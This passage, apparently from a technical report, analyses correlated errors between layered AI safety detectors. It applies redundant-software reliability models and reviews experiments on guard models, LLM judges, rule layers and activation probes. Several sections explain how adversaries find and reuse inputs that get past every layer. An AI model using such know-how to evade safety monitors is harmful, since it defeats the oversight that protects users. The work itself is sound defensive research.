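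A program that fails on an input corresponds to a layer that misses a harmful case, so this field's mathematics applies unchanged to stacks of detectors.

### Cases of unequal difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs can fail on the same inputs even if their developers never influenced each other. Their model starts from the population of all programs that developers might write for one specification, and θ(x) is the share of that population that would fail on input x. For a stack of detectors, the population is all the detectors that developers might build for one job, and θ(x) measures the difficulty of harmful case x as the share of those detectors that would miss it. Building two layers independently means drawing two detectors from the population at random, without letting the first draw affect the second.

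On a case of difficulty θ, both layers miss with probability θ². The joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all harmful cases, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

joint miss rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the multiplication argument's prediction. The second is never negative and is zero only if every case is equally difficult.

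Suppose each layer's probability of missing a case, θ, is 0.01 for 90% of harmful cases and 0.91 for the other 10%. The mean of θ is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10, so each layer misses 10% of harmful cases. The variance is 0.0729, so both layers miss the same case 0.10² + 0.0729, or about 8.3%, of the time, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

This happens because a case that the first layer misses is probably hard. About 91 of every 100 cases it misses are hard, and the second layer misses 91% of those. In total, the second layer misses about 83% of the cases that the first layer missed, compared with 10% of all harmful cases. The φ coefficient between the two layers' errors is about 0.81.

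Adding layers from the same population reduces misses slowly. Under the veto rule, the share of harmful cases that n layers all miss is the average of θⁿ. Ten layers in this example would still miss 3.9% of harmful cases, while multiplying their miss rates gives one in ten billion.

Coincident failures can also greatly reduce the benefit of voting when no input is very difficult. Eckhardt and Lee modeled an invented population of programs in which 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and no input causes more than a tenth of them to fail. A single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs would cut that rate by a factor of more than 100,000 if failures were independent, but in the model it cuts the rate by a factor of about 100. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen programs in the model, compared with five if failures were independent.

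The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that developers might build. A particular pair can do much better or worse, and its two programs might even fail on entirely different inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that nobody is likely to know θ for a real system, because estimating it would take many independently built versions. The model therefore explains why we should expect overlap, but it can't replace measuring the overlap between a developer's actual layers.

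### Methods that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee draw both versions from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that developers build by different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own population and its own difficulties, θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes

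joint miss rate = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

When the cases that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the covariance is negative, and the two layers share fewer misses than independent layers would.

Suppose half of all harmful requests are blunt and half are disguised. Type A layers miss 1% of the blunt requests and 19% of the disguised ones, while type B layers miss 19% of the blunt requests and 1% of the disguised ones. Every layer then misses 10% overall. A type A layer and a type B layer both miss 0.01 × 0.19, or 0.19%, of each kind of request, and therefore 0.19% of all requests. This is about a fifth of the 1% expected if their errors were independent. Two type A layers both miss 1.81% of all requests.

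A small group of cases that both methods often miss is enough to cancel this advantage. If 5% of the requests are replaced with ones that each type of layer misses 90% of the time, each layer's miss rate rises to 14%. Independent errors would then give a joint miss rate of 2%, but the actual rate is 4.2%, nearly all of it from the new requests.

Littlewood and Miller used two sets of experimental programs to estimate the correlation between difficulties. It was positive for one set and negative for the other, but Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case contrived because researchers had planted the errors in that experiment. They see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation for a real system.

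Combining different methods can still help when the covariance is positive. The joint miss rate of a mixed pair, with one layer of type A and one of type B, is never higher than the average of the joint miss rates for two type A layers and two type B layers. But if one method produces much weaker layers, the mixed pair can have a higher joint miss rate than two layers of the better type. Two mediocre methods with very different weak points can also outperform two better methods with similar weak points.

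Littlewood and Miller also proved that, when the methods are equally good and the layers are combined by a veto rule, developers should spread the layers over the methods as evenly as possible. With five layers and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. The result doesn't hold for majority voting, where a mixture of methods can do worse than a single method.

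### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported the first experiment designed specifically to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students agreed not to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson used a different set for each one so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

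They then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 that would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently, a difference of about 100 standard deviations. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

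In some pairs, one program failed on every input that the other failed on. For example, one program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of these and on 613 others. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be 0.3. Other pairs shared no failures, including many in which each program failed hundreds of times.

About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved two or more versions. Several students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero between them, but forgot 180 degrees. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of the same inputs. In another case, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give wrong results when the computer rounds its numbers. This made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but caused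 a shared failure on only eight inputs. The same mistake can therefore lead to very different amounts of overlap, depending on the rest of the program.

When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task they found hardest, the answers were very similar, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. Knight and Leveson also suggest that ordinary testing removes one programmer's individual mistakes more easily than common misconceptions, so the surviving faults are mostly shared.

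Combining several versions by majority vote still made failures much rarer. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the average group of three failed on 0.004%. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment had not tested the method properly. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a development process with rules for keeping teams apart, protocols for communicating with them and explicit requirements for diversity. The critics called Knight and Leveson's process casual and their 200 acceptance tests inadequate, and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed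 most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment with six programs in six languages, where they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the critics had counted faults rather than failures. Two programs fail together if they both give a wrong output on the same input, whether or not their code contains the same fault. Many of the coincident failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. The UCLA group had reported faults but never tested whether failures were independent.

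Knight and Leveson noted that their programs failed far less often than those in an earlier UCLA experiment, with an average failure rate of 0.07% against 27%. They conceded that this comparison may be unfair, because the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. The students had already tested their own programs, so the 200 tests were only an entry check for the experiment. Knight and Leveson agreed that the process would not have been thorough enough for software that lives depend on.

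Their strongest evidence is a replication by a group led by Eckhardt at NASA, in which John Kelly, one of the critics, took part. The group collected the same kind of data from 20 programs written at four universities, using a method close to that of the UCLA experiment. It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The critics had no controlled comparison to show that a stricter process would have left fewer shared faults, though they may be right. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the programs for this task did not fail independently. The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so the tenfold excess is not a reliable estimate for other systems.

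Two safeguards can miss the same request for different reasons. A pattern list might miss it because nobody wrote the right pattern, while a guard model might miss it because nothing similar appeared in its training data.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Reliability engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when a single event or condition disables several components at once. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

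The usual measure is the beta factor, β, the chance that the cause of one component's failure also makes the others fail. If two layers each miss a share p of harmful cases, and the misses without a common cause are independent, the joint miss rate is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With miss rates of 10% and a β of 0.2, this gives a joint miss rate of 2% + 0.64%, or about 2.6%. With miss rates of 1%, it gives 0.21%, compared with 0.01% under independence. The first term shrinks in proportion to p and the second in proportion to p², so the first accounts for nearly all joint misses when miss rates are low.

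The formula describes a simple variation in difficulty, where a few cases defeat every layer (θ = 1) and the rest are equally easy. Eckhardt and Lee's model also covers cases in between, such as those that defeat most detectors but not all.

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites observed values of β between 0.07 and 0.4 for hardware. In one example, a system works if at least two of its three components work, and it may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. To meet that limit, each component could fail 18 times in 1,000 demands if the components failed independently, but only about 5 times with realistic common causes.

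A single β can mislead because β may change as the components improve. Suppose two layers each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful cases, including the same 20 from a common cause. The developers then fix 60 of the other 80 misses in each layer. Each layer now misses 40 cases, but the number missed by both has fallen only from about 26 to about 20, and β has risen from 0.2 to 0.5. Littlewood considers such a rise possible and says there is little hard evidence either way. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind shared failures, which suggests that β can rise.

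### Common causes in learned detectors

In these models, difficulty is relative to a population of detectors, so whatever those detectors have in common affects which cases are difficult. If most guard models saw little Swahili in training, most of them will miss a harmful request in Swahili, even though any Swahili speaker would recognise it.

Researchers have studied shared training data longer than any other common cause of shared errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed summarise the standard account, in which classifiers in a group make similar errors because developers train them on overlapping samples from the same source. The usual remedies are to train the classifiers on different samples or features, use different types of classifier, or penalise agreement during training. Detectors from different companies can have the same problem if the companies train on the same public collections of harmful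 prompts.

Detectors trained on shared data can also learn the same shortcut. If all the harmful examples come from one collection and all the benign ones from another, a classifier can do well in training by recognising each collection's style. Alotaibi and Ahmed found signs of this in the probe on an early layer of their model. The probe separated two harmless collections from each other better than it separated harmful prompts from benign ones. Two detectors trained on the same harmful and benign collections could both learn the difference in style, and would then both miss harmful requests written like the benign examples.

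Labels matter most for borderline cases. In one of the collections of agent actions that Yang used, a person relabeled 224 actions without seeing the original labels and disagreed with 31 of them. If two developers take their labels from the same annotators or the same model, both detectors will learn the same answers to such cases and will make the same errors when those answers are wrong. Yang's final collection leaves out the disputed actions, so it cannot be used to measure how many shared errors they would have caused.

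Shared labels don't necessarily produce strong overlap in errors, though. Cunningham and colleagues showed this with a probe trained on a related classifier's labels. The probe uses the protected model's activations, so it can be right about cases where the text alone gives a classifier too little information.

A shared base model may also cause guard models to miss the same cases, but its effect is harder to measure. Developers usually make a guard model by fine-tuning a general language model, and two guard models with the same base start with the same vocabulary and the same knowledge of languages and slang. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples may leave many gaps in that knowledge unfilled. Measuring how much overlap this causes would require guard models that differ only in their base.

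Detectors can depend on the same model without sharing any training data. Apart from the two probes, the trained safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack had no training data in common, but they all protected the same model. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite research showing that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a model's answers. An input that gets the model past those words may also make errors more likely in a filter that uses the model's word probabilities, a probe that reads its activations, and a safeguard that queries it several times.

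Testing can introduce another common cause. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. Safeguard developers often collect successful attacks and improve their layers until the layers catch them. If they use the same collection for every layer, the layers will all improve on the same attacks and remain untested on the rest. Knight and Leveson avoided this effect by giving each program its own set of 200 tests.

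These causes are hard to tell apart. Alotaibi and Ahmed list case difficulty, the choice of test cases, the aim of the attack and the shared grader as competing explanations for any overlap they observe. When they excluded the guard model, difficulty accounted for 71% of the association between their remaining safeguards. It accounted for 32% to 62% of the overlap between Yang's LLM judges, depending on how Yang estimated the share and defined a miss. The cause matters to a developer who wants to reduce the overlap. New training data may help if two layers miss the same cases because they learned from the same examples, but it will help much less if the text doesn't contain enough information to identify those cases as harmful.

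### When an opponent chooses the inputs

The models described so far assume that inputs arrive with fixed frequencies. That is reasonable for a reactor or an aircraft, because nobody chooses its inputs to trigger programming errors. In 2004, Littlewood and Strigini applied the theory of redundant systems to security. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed's summary, they argued that the adversary is the common cause of failure there.

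An opponent can change how often each kind of case occurs. Take the earlier example, in which layers miss 1% of easy cases and 91% of hard ones, and let the share of hard cases grow:

| Share of hard cases | Each layer misses | Independence predicts for both | Both miss | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 46% | 21.2% | 41.4% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 91% | 82.8% | 82.8% | 0 |

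The layers are the same in every row. In the last row, every case is equally difficult, so the variance is zero and the layers' errors are independent, but more than four-fifths of the attacks still get past both. A low φ on attack traffic can therefore mean that the attacker has stopped sending attacks that are easy to detect.

Layers with opposite weak points resist an opponent better than layers with the same ones. In the earlier example, layers A and B jointly miss 0.19% of blunt requests and 0.19% of disguised ones, so an opponent gains nothing by sending only one kind. Against two layers of type A, an opponent who sends only disguised requests raises the joint miss rate from 1.8% to 3.6%. But if each layer misses 90% of some third kind of request, an opponent who finds it can get 81% of attempts past both layers, even if such requests are rare in ordinary traffic. The highest value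 of θ_A × θ_B for any kind of request therefore matters more against an opponent than the average.

Attackers can also reuse an input that gets past every layer. Littlewood and colleagues note that a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until someone fixes the fault. The same is true of a rule layer, and of any other detector that always gives the same verdict on the same text. A joint miss that occurs once in 10,000 inputs is rare in a reliability estimate, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly until a developer fixes it.

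A low joint miss rate still makes the gap harder to find. An attacker who tries requests at random needs about 12 attempts on average if the joint miss rate is 8.3%, and about 530 if it is 0.19%. Real attackers learn from each failure, so they need fewer attempts, and they need the fewest when the layers depend on the same property of an input. Alotaibi and Ahmed, citing earlier work on groups of classifiers, point out that an attacker who targets a shared property can defeat the whole group with the effort needed to defeat one member.

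## Which differences between layers reduce shared misses

To complement an existing layer, a developer can add one that uses a different detection method (such as text patterns instead of a language model), a language model from another vendor, or a different signal (such as the protected model's activations instead of its text). By Littlewood and Miller's formula, any of these differences reduces shared misses only if it changes which cases are hard to detect. So far, measurements best support changing the method and show little benefit from changing the vendor. The effect of changing the signal is not yet settled.

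### Text patterns and language models

Yang tested layers that use different methods by running a rule layer and four LLM judges on 1,119 labeled agent actions. No attacker adapted to the rule layer or the judges. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, although the older Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests meant for Opus 5. Each judge rated five kinds of risk and then chose to allow the action, warn about it, block it, or send it to a human for review.

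If requests for human review count as catches, 7 of the 560 harmful actions got past both the rule layer and Opus, about as many as expected if their errors were independent. Haiku and Opus both let through the same 29, nearly five times as many as expected.

The other pairs follow the same pattern:

| Pairs | Requests for review count as | Median φ (range) | Median φ/φ_max | n_mult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
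| Rule layer and a judge (4 pairs) | catches | 0.002 (−0.038 to 0.041) | 0.002 | 1.80–2.13 |
| Two judges (6 pairs) | catches | 0.342 (0.146 to 0.604) | 0.697 | 1.21–1.57 |
| Rule layer and a judge (4 pairs) | misses | 0.014 (−0.025 to 0.051) | 0.018 | 1.86–2.09 |
| Two judges (6 pairs) | misses | 0.430 (0.328 to 0.603) | 0.501 | 1.22–1.44 |

Under either count, Yang detected significant overlap in all six pairs of judges and in none of the pairs that included the rule layer. Adding judges helped only gradually. When requests for review count as misses, all four judges together have an n_mult of 1.65, lower than that of the rule layer paired with any single judge.

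The pattern was more stable than the judges' miss rates. When Yang repeated the Claude verdicts with fixed model versions, including Sonnet 4.6 in place of Sonnet 5, Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21. But with requests for review again counted as misses, φ stayed between 0.34 and 0.58 for pairs of judges and between −0.05 and 0.04 for pairs with the rule layer. This is evidence that the pattern holds across model versions, but the repeat used the same actions, so it doesn't test whether the pattern holds for other kinds of action.

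A plausible explanation is that different actions are hard for the two methods. A pattern matches a dangerous string however innocent the rest of the command looks, while a judge can detect a harmful purpose that no pattern covers. Yang also tested whether disguise caused the judges' shared misses. In 65 of the harmful actions, the command was concealed, for instance by encoding. Among actions of similar difficulty, two judges jointly missed the concealed ones less often than the others. This evidence is weak because each comparison includes at most three joint misses on concealed commands, but it does not support disguise as the common cause.

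#### How far the result extends

The two kinds of pair differ most clearly when all the actions are pooled, but the actions come from three rather different collections. The rule layer's developers tuned it on the first. They wrote the second later and added a new rule whenever an action exposed a gap. The rule layer missed only about 6% of harmful actions in each of these two collections. It missed 46 of 87 in the third, which covers cloud accounts, software deployment and similar matters that the rules were not written for. Within each collection, the rule layer's pairs still have the higher n_mult, but the samples are small. When Yang compared each of these pairs with each pair of judges, the 95% intervals overlapped in at least 22 of 24 comparisons per collection.

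Pooling the collections may hide some overlap. In the pooled data, two of the four pairs with the rule layer have odds ratios below 1, which would mean slightly complementary errors. When Yang compared actions only within the same collection, all four odds ratios were above 1, ranging from 1.7 to 4.0, though none was statistically significant. If the collection that is hardest for the rule layer is easy for the judges, pooling will make their errors look less related than they are within each collection. The formal test for independence also failed, so a moderate overlap between the rule layer and the judges remains possible.

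On data from another team, the rule layer was still a better complement to a judge than another judge was, but the advantage was much smaller. Yang ran the rule layer and the three Claude judges on 558 shell scripts from RedCode-Exec, a public collection of risky code. Counting requests for review as misses, the rule layer missed 431 scripts and the judges missed between 336 and 407. On the scale from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for independence, pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, while pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rule layer's pairs had scored 0.86 to 1.10 on the original actions. Most of the rule layer's overlap with the judges on RedCode-Exec came from scripts that were hard for every layer.

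Independent errors are also of limited use if a layer misses too much. A rule layer that misses 53% of harmful cloud actions will let through about half of what any judge misses, even if its errors are independent of the judge's.

It is also unclear why the judges fail together. Yang estimated how much of their excess overlap comes from actions that are hard for every layer. Yang scored each action's difficulty as the share of other layers that missed it, then compared two judges only on actions with the same score. When the score is based on only the other two judges, difficulty accounts for 54% of the excess if requests for review count as catches and 62% if they count as misses. Adding the rule layer to the score lowers these figures to 32% and 48%. The rule layer's misses reveal little about which actions are hard for judges, so including it makes the score less accurate. The rest of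 the excess might come from a weakness the judges share, or from difficulty the score fails to capture.

Pattern matching and chat models are very different methods, and Yang did not test anything in between, such as a guard model or a probe. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined such methods, but tested them against an adaptive attacker. No pair of their safeguards clearly overlapped more than two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model did, so their experiment can't show whether the choice of methods mattered.

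### When a judge asks for human review

The judges differ in how often they send a harmful action to a human. GPT-5.5 did so 47 times, Haiku 17 times, Sonnet 12 times and Opus twice. Yang reports that five conclusions reversed depending on whether these verdicts counted as catches or misses. Each time, counting them as catches favoured GPT-5.5:

| Conclusion about | Requests for review count as catches | Requests for review count as misses |
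|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's accuracy | misses 1.4%, by far the fewest of any judge | misses 9.8%, close to Opus at 10.9% |
| GPT-5.5's overlap with the other judges | φ of 0.15 to 0.25 | φ of 0.33 or more |
| Stacks of the rule layer and a judge against stacks of two judges | rule layer stacks significantly better in 6 of 12 comparisons | significantly better in all 12 |
| Adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges | catches 21 more actions | catches 13 more actions |
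| n_mult of GPT-5.5 with a Claude judge | 1.40–1.57, against 1.21–1.32 for two Claude judges | 1.34–1.44, against 1.22–1.32 for two Claude judges |

The third conclusion becomes firmer and a gap in the fifth shrinks by about half, so "reversed" is too strong for some of these changes. The ranking by joint misses reverses more clearly. If requests for review count as catches, all four judges together miss 5 actions, fewer than the 7 to 10 missed by the rule layer with a single Claude judge. If they count as misses, the four judges together miss 19, more than the 7 to 14 missed by the rule layer with one Claude judge.

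The number of misses can distort φ as a measure of overlap, as GPT-5.5's low values show. When requests for review count as catches, GPT-5.5 missed only 8 actions, and Opus missed 6 of them. Because Opus missed 59 actions in total, φ could not have exceeded 0.35 even if Opus had missed all 8. The observed value of 0.25 is about 72% of that maximum, which indicates heavy overlap. When requests for review count as misses, GPT-5.5 missed 55 actions, and Opus missed 27 of them. φ rises to 0.40, although the share of GPT-5.5's misses that Opus repeats falls from three-quarters to about half.

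Even when a reviewer is available, counting every request for review as a catch assumes that the reviewer always stops the action. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, paid testers refused only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. If reviewers stopped the same share of the 47 actions that GPT-5.5 passed to them, its miss rate would be 8.7%, compared with 1.4% if they stopped all 47 and 9.8% if they stopped none. Reviewers who know that a judge flagged the action may do better than those testers, who saw the dangerous command as an ordinary approval prompt.

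### Language models from different vendors

A developer who already uses one LLM judge can easily add another from a different company. Yang tested how much this helps by running DeepSeek V4 Flash, a judge from a third vendor, on 431 harmful actions from two of the three collections. With requests for review counted as misses, DeepSeek's misses correlated with those of the other judges at a φ of 0.40 to 0.50, and with those of the rule layer at 0.06. Pairing DeepSeek with another judge gave an n_mult of 1.26 to 1.34, close to the 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude judges on the full set.

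GPT-5.5 did slightly better with the Claude judges, at 1.34 to 1.44. But its verdicts came from an earlier collection with much larger batches and no record of the model version, so the difference may not be due to the vendor. All the judges also worked from the same kind of prompt, with the same list of risks and the same four verdict options. These shared instructions could lead them to make the same errors, and Yang did not test whether judges with different instructions would share fewer errors.

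#### Shared errors in general tests

Models from different vendors also share errors on questions unrelated to safety. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions). On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On HELM, the figures were 60% and 33%.

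Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models agree most. Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 points on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was 5 points higher on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 13.5 points higher on HELM. The most accurate models from different companies may therefore agree on wrong answers more than weak models from the same company do.

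Models from different vendors may also be connected. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Using both as judges would have been almost no better than using one on these questions.

These percentages can't be converted into a φ for two safeguards. If detectors can only answer "harmful" or "benign", two that are both wrong about a case always give the same wrong answer, so Kim and colleagues' measure would be 100% for every pair, however rarely the two were wrong about the same cases. Their baseline also assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely. If models are more likely to choose one wrong option than the others, even models with little in common will agree more often than the baseline predicts.

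Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that applies more directly to detectors. *Chance adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA) has the same form as kappa:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Goel and colleagues calculate the chance agreement for two independent models that are as accurate as the real ones and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 49% of the questions and both wrong on 9%. When both are wrong, they would pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, which adds 3% and brings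 the chance agreement to 52%. If the models agree on 70% of the questions, CAPA is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38.

With only two options and no probabilities, CAPA is identical to the kappa of the two models' error records.

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. A preliminary analysis that included models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer, suggests that using a different network architecture may not be enough to reverse the trend.

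Errors in the answer key could explain part of this trend, because they add false joint errors, as wrong labels do in a test of safeguards. If the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 questions, those questions would make up about 5% of the recorded errors for a model that scores 60%, but about 20% for a model that scores 90%. Correcting for accuracy doesn't remove this effect. However, many of the models scored well below 90%, so errors in the key are unlikely to explain the whole trend.

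Shared errors also matter when one model checks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Controlling for the models' accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen judge rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

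An output layer judges the protected model's answers in a similar way. If it resembles that model, it might accept an answer that the model wrongly considers harmless. This is a reason to avoid using closely related models for the two roles, but these two studies measured mistakes of knowledge and reasoning, not judgments about harm.

#### Mixed panels of safety judges

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *HeteroGuard*, tested mixed groups of safety judges. They formed all 20 possible panels of three from six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters from different families. Each panel flagged an answer if at least two of its members classified it as harmful. The comparison panel was three runs of Llama 3.1 8B. Both kinds of panel judged the same answers, which five protected models had given to 5,000 prompts. A much larger Qwen model supplied the reference labels.

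For the mixed panels, the table gives the median of all 20:

| Protected model | Misses, mixed panels | Misses, three runs of Llama | False positives, mixed panels | False positives, three runs of Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 56.4% | 50.4% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 58.6% | 48.6% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 78.4% | 69.4% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.5% | 62.1% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.8% | 63.4% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

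Chen and colleagues emphasise the results for the two GLM models, where a larger share of the mixed panels' flags was correct. They suggest that flagging fewer answers does not fully explain this. But the mixed panels also missed more harmful answers from both models. In every row, the panel with fewer misses has more false positives, as we would expect if the panels differed only in how readily they flagged answers. A fairer test of diversity would compare the two panels' misses at the same false-positive rate.

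The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of diversity from the quality of the individual judges. Llama strikes a different balance between misses and false positives than the other five models do. Chen and colleagues would have needed panels of three runs of each model to separate the two effects. The labels may also have favoured the half of the mixed panels that include a small Qwen model, which may share errors with the large Qwen model that produced the labels. Chen and colleagues checked the labels for 100 sampled answers against another model, which agreed on 99, but few of those answers were harmful.

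Chen and colleagues describe one harmful story that all three runs of Llama passed, while judges from the Qwen and Gemma families both flagged it. This shows how a mixed panel can help, but one case doesn't show how often it does. They report no φ or joint miss rate for pairs of judges, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the strong overlap Yang found between vendors. Their panels also use majority voting, whereas under a veto rule one judge flagging the story would have been enough for the panel to flag it.

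### Layers that receive different signals

Two classifiers that use the same method can still receive different information. In Anthropic's earlier system, one received the prompt and the other only the answer. Some attacks got past both, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that receives the prompt and the answer together. Human attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the new one, less than half the rate.

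With so few weaknesses, the difference could be due to chance. If the two systems were equally robust, we would see a split at least this favourable to the new one about a quarter of the time. The new classifier was also larger than the answer-only classifier it replaced. Still, these attacks show that layers which check separate signals can miss the same attack if the harm is only apparent when a layer sees both signals.

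A probe differs more because it receives the protected model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two external classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and another about a third of its size. They used about 7,000 exchanges in which human attackers tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers had not been trained on any exchanges from these attackers. They averaged the scores of each pair and kept the false-positive rate at their usual 0.1%.

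Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier let through the fewest attacks, while combining the two external classifiers was only modestly better than using one. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the difference to rank correlations, which were lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two external classifiers.

This comparison appeared in January 2026, seven months before Alotaibi and Ahmed reported finding no earlier measurement of how much any two safeguards' errors differ. Their claim can be true only for yes-or-no error records, because a correlation between two safeguards' scores also measures how similarly they behave.

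Cunningham and colleagues describe the probe and the external classifiers as making "more independent errors", but they calculated the correlation between scores over all the attack exchanges, most of which neither layer misses. The two layers may still miss the same difficult attacks. The benefit of averaging the scores also depends on how they correlate on benign conversations, which determine the threshold, but the published correlations cover only attacks.

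Besides a lower correlation, the probe's greater accuracy could explain the better result. On its own, the probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller external classifier and nearly as few as the Haiku classifier. In an invented example, the separation between harmful and benign scores is 3 for the Haiku classifier, 2.95 for the probe and 2.6 for the smaller classifier. Every pair has a correlation of 0.8, and all scores follow a bell curve. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the Haiku classifier alone misses 25% of attacks. With the best possible weights, its average with the smaller classifier misses 24% and its average with the probe misses 21%. In this example, the probe's greater accuracy is enough to produce the order that Cunningham and colleagues observed, with no difference in correlation.

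Because they tuned each pair's weights on the test exchanges, the size of the gap between the pairs is also somewhat uncertain.

Even if the lower correlation caused part of the improvement, the use of activations may not explain why the correlation was lower. The probe relied on Claude Sonnet 4, while the Haiku classifier came from a smaller model. The probe also used a simple linear method and was trained on numerical scores from another classifier instead of yes-or-no labels. Any of these differences could have changed which attacks the probe missed. Cunningham and colleagues reported that numerical scores and yes-or-no labels gave similar results, so the labels are a less likely explanation.

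A cleaner experiment would pair the Haiku classifier with the probe, then with a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, and count each pair's joint misses at the same false-positive rate. If the probe shared fewer misses with the Haiku classifier than the text classifier did, the larger model could not explain the difference. Anthropic already has such a text classifier and used its scores to train the probe.

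## Overlap in false positives and its cost

Two layers that each flag 1% of benign cases might flag the same ones or entirely different ones. Under the veto rule, it's better if they flag the same ones, because a second block does no further harm to a user whose request is already blocked. Overlap in false positives changes a veto stack's error rate much less than overlap in misses does.

### How many benign cases a pair blocks

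Suppose layer A flags a share f₁ of benign cases, layer B flags a share f₂, and both flag a share f₁₂. Adding f₁ and f₂ counts the shared cases twice, so

false-positive rate under the veto rule = f₁ + f₂ − f₁₂.

The shared part is between zero and the smaller of the two rates, so the stack's rate lies between the larger rate and the sum of the two. For two layers at 1%, that range is 1% to 2%, and independent errors give 1.99%. A developer who assumes independence will therefore overestimate the false positives by at most a factor of two. If A flags 1% and B flags only 0.1%, the range narrows to 1% to 1.1%.

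Overlap can change the joint miss rate far more than the false-positive rate under the veto rule. Two layers that each miss 1% of harmful cases jointly miss 0.01% if their errors are independent and 1%, a hundred times as many, if they miss the same cases. The joint miss rate consists only of shared errors, whereas the false-positive rate under the veto rule is the sum of the two layers' rates minus the shared errors.

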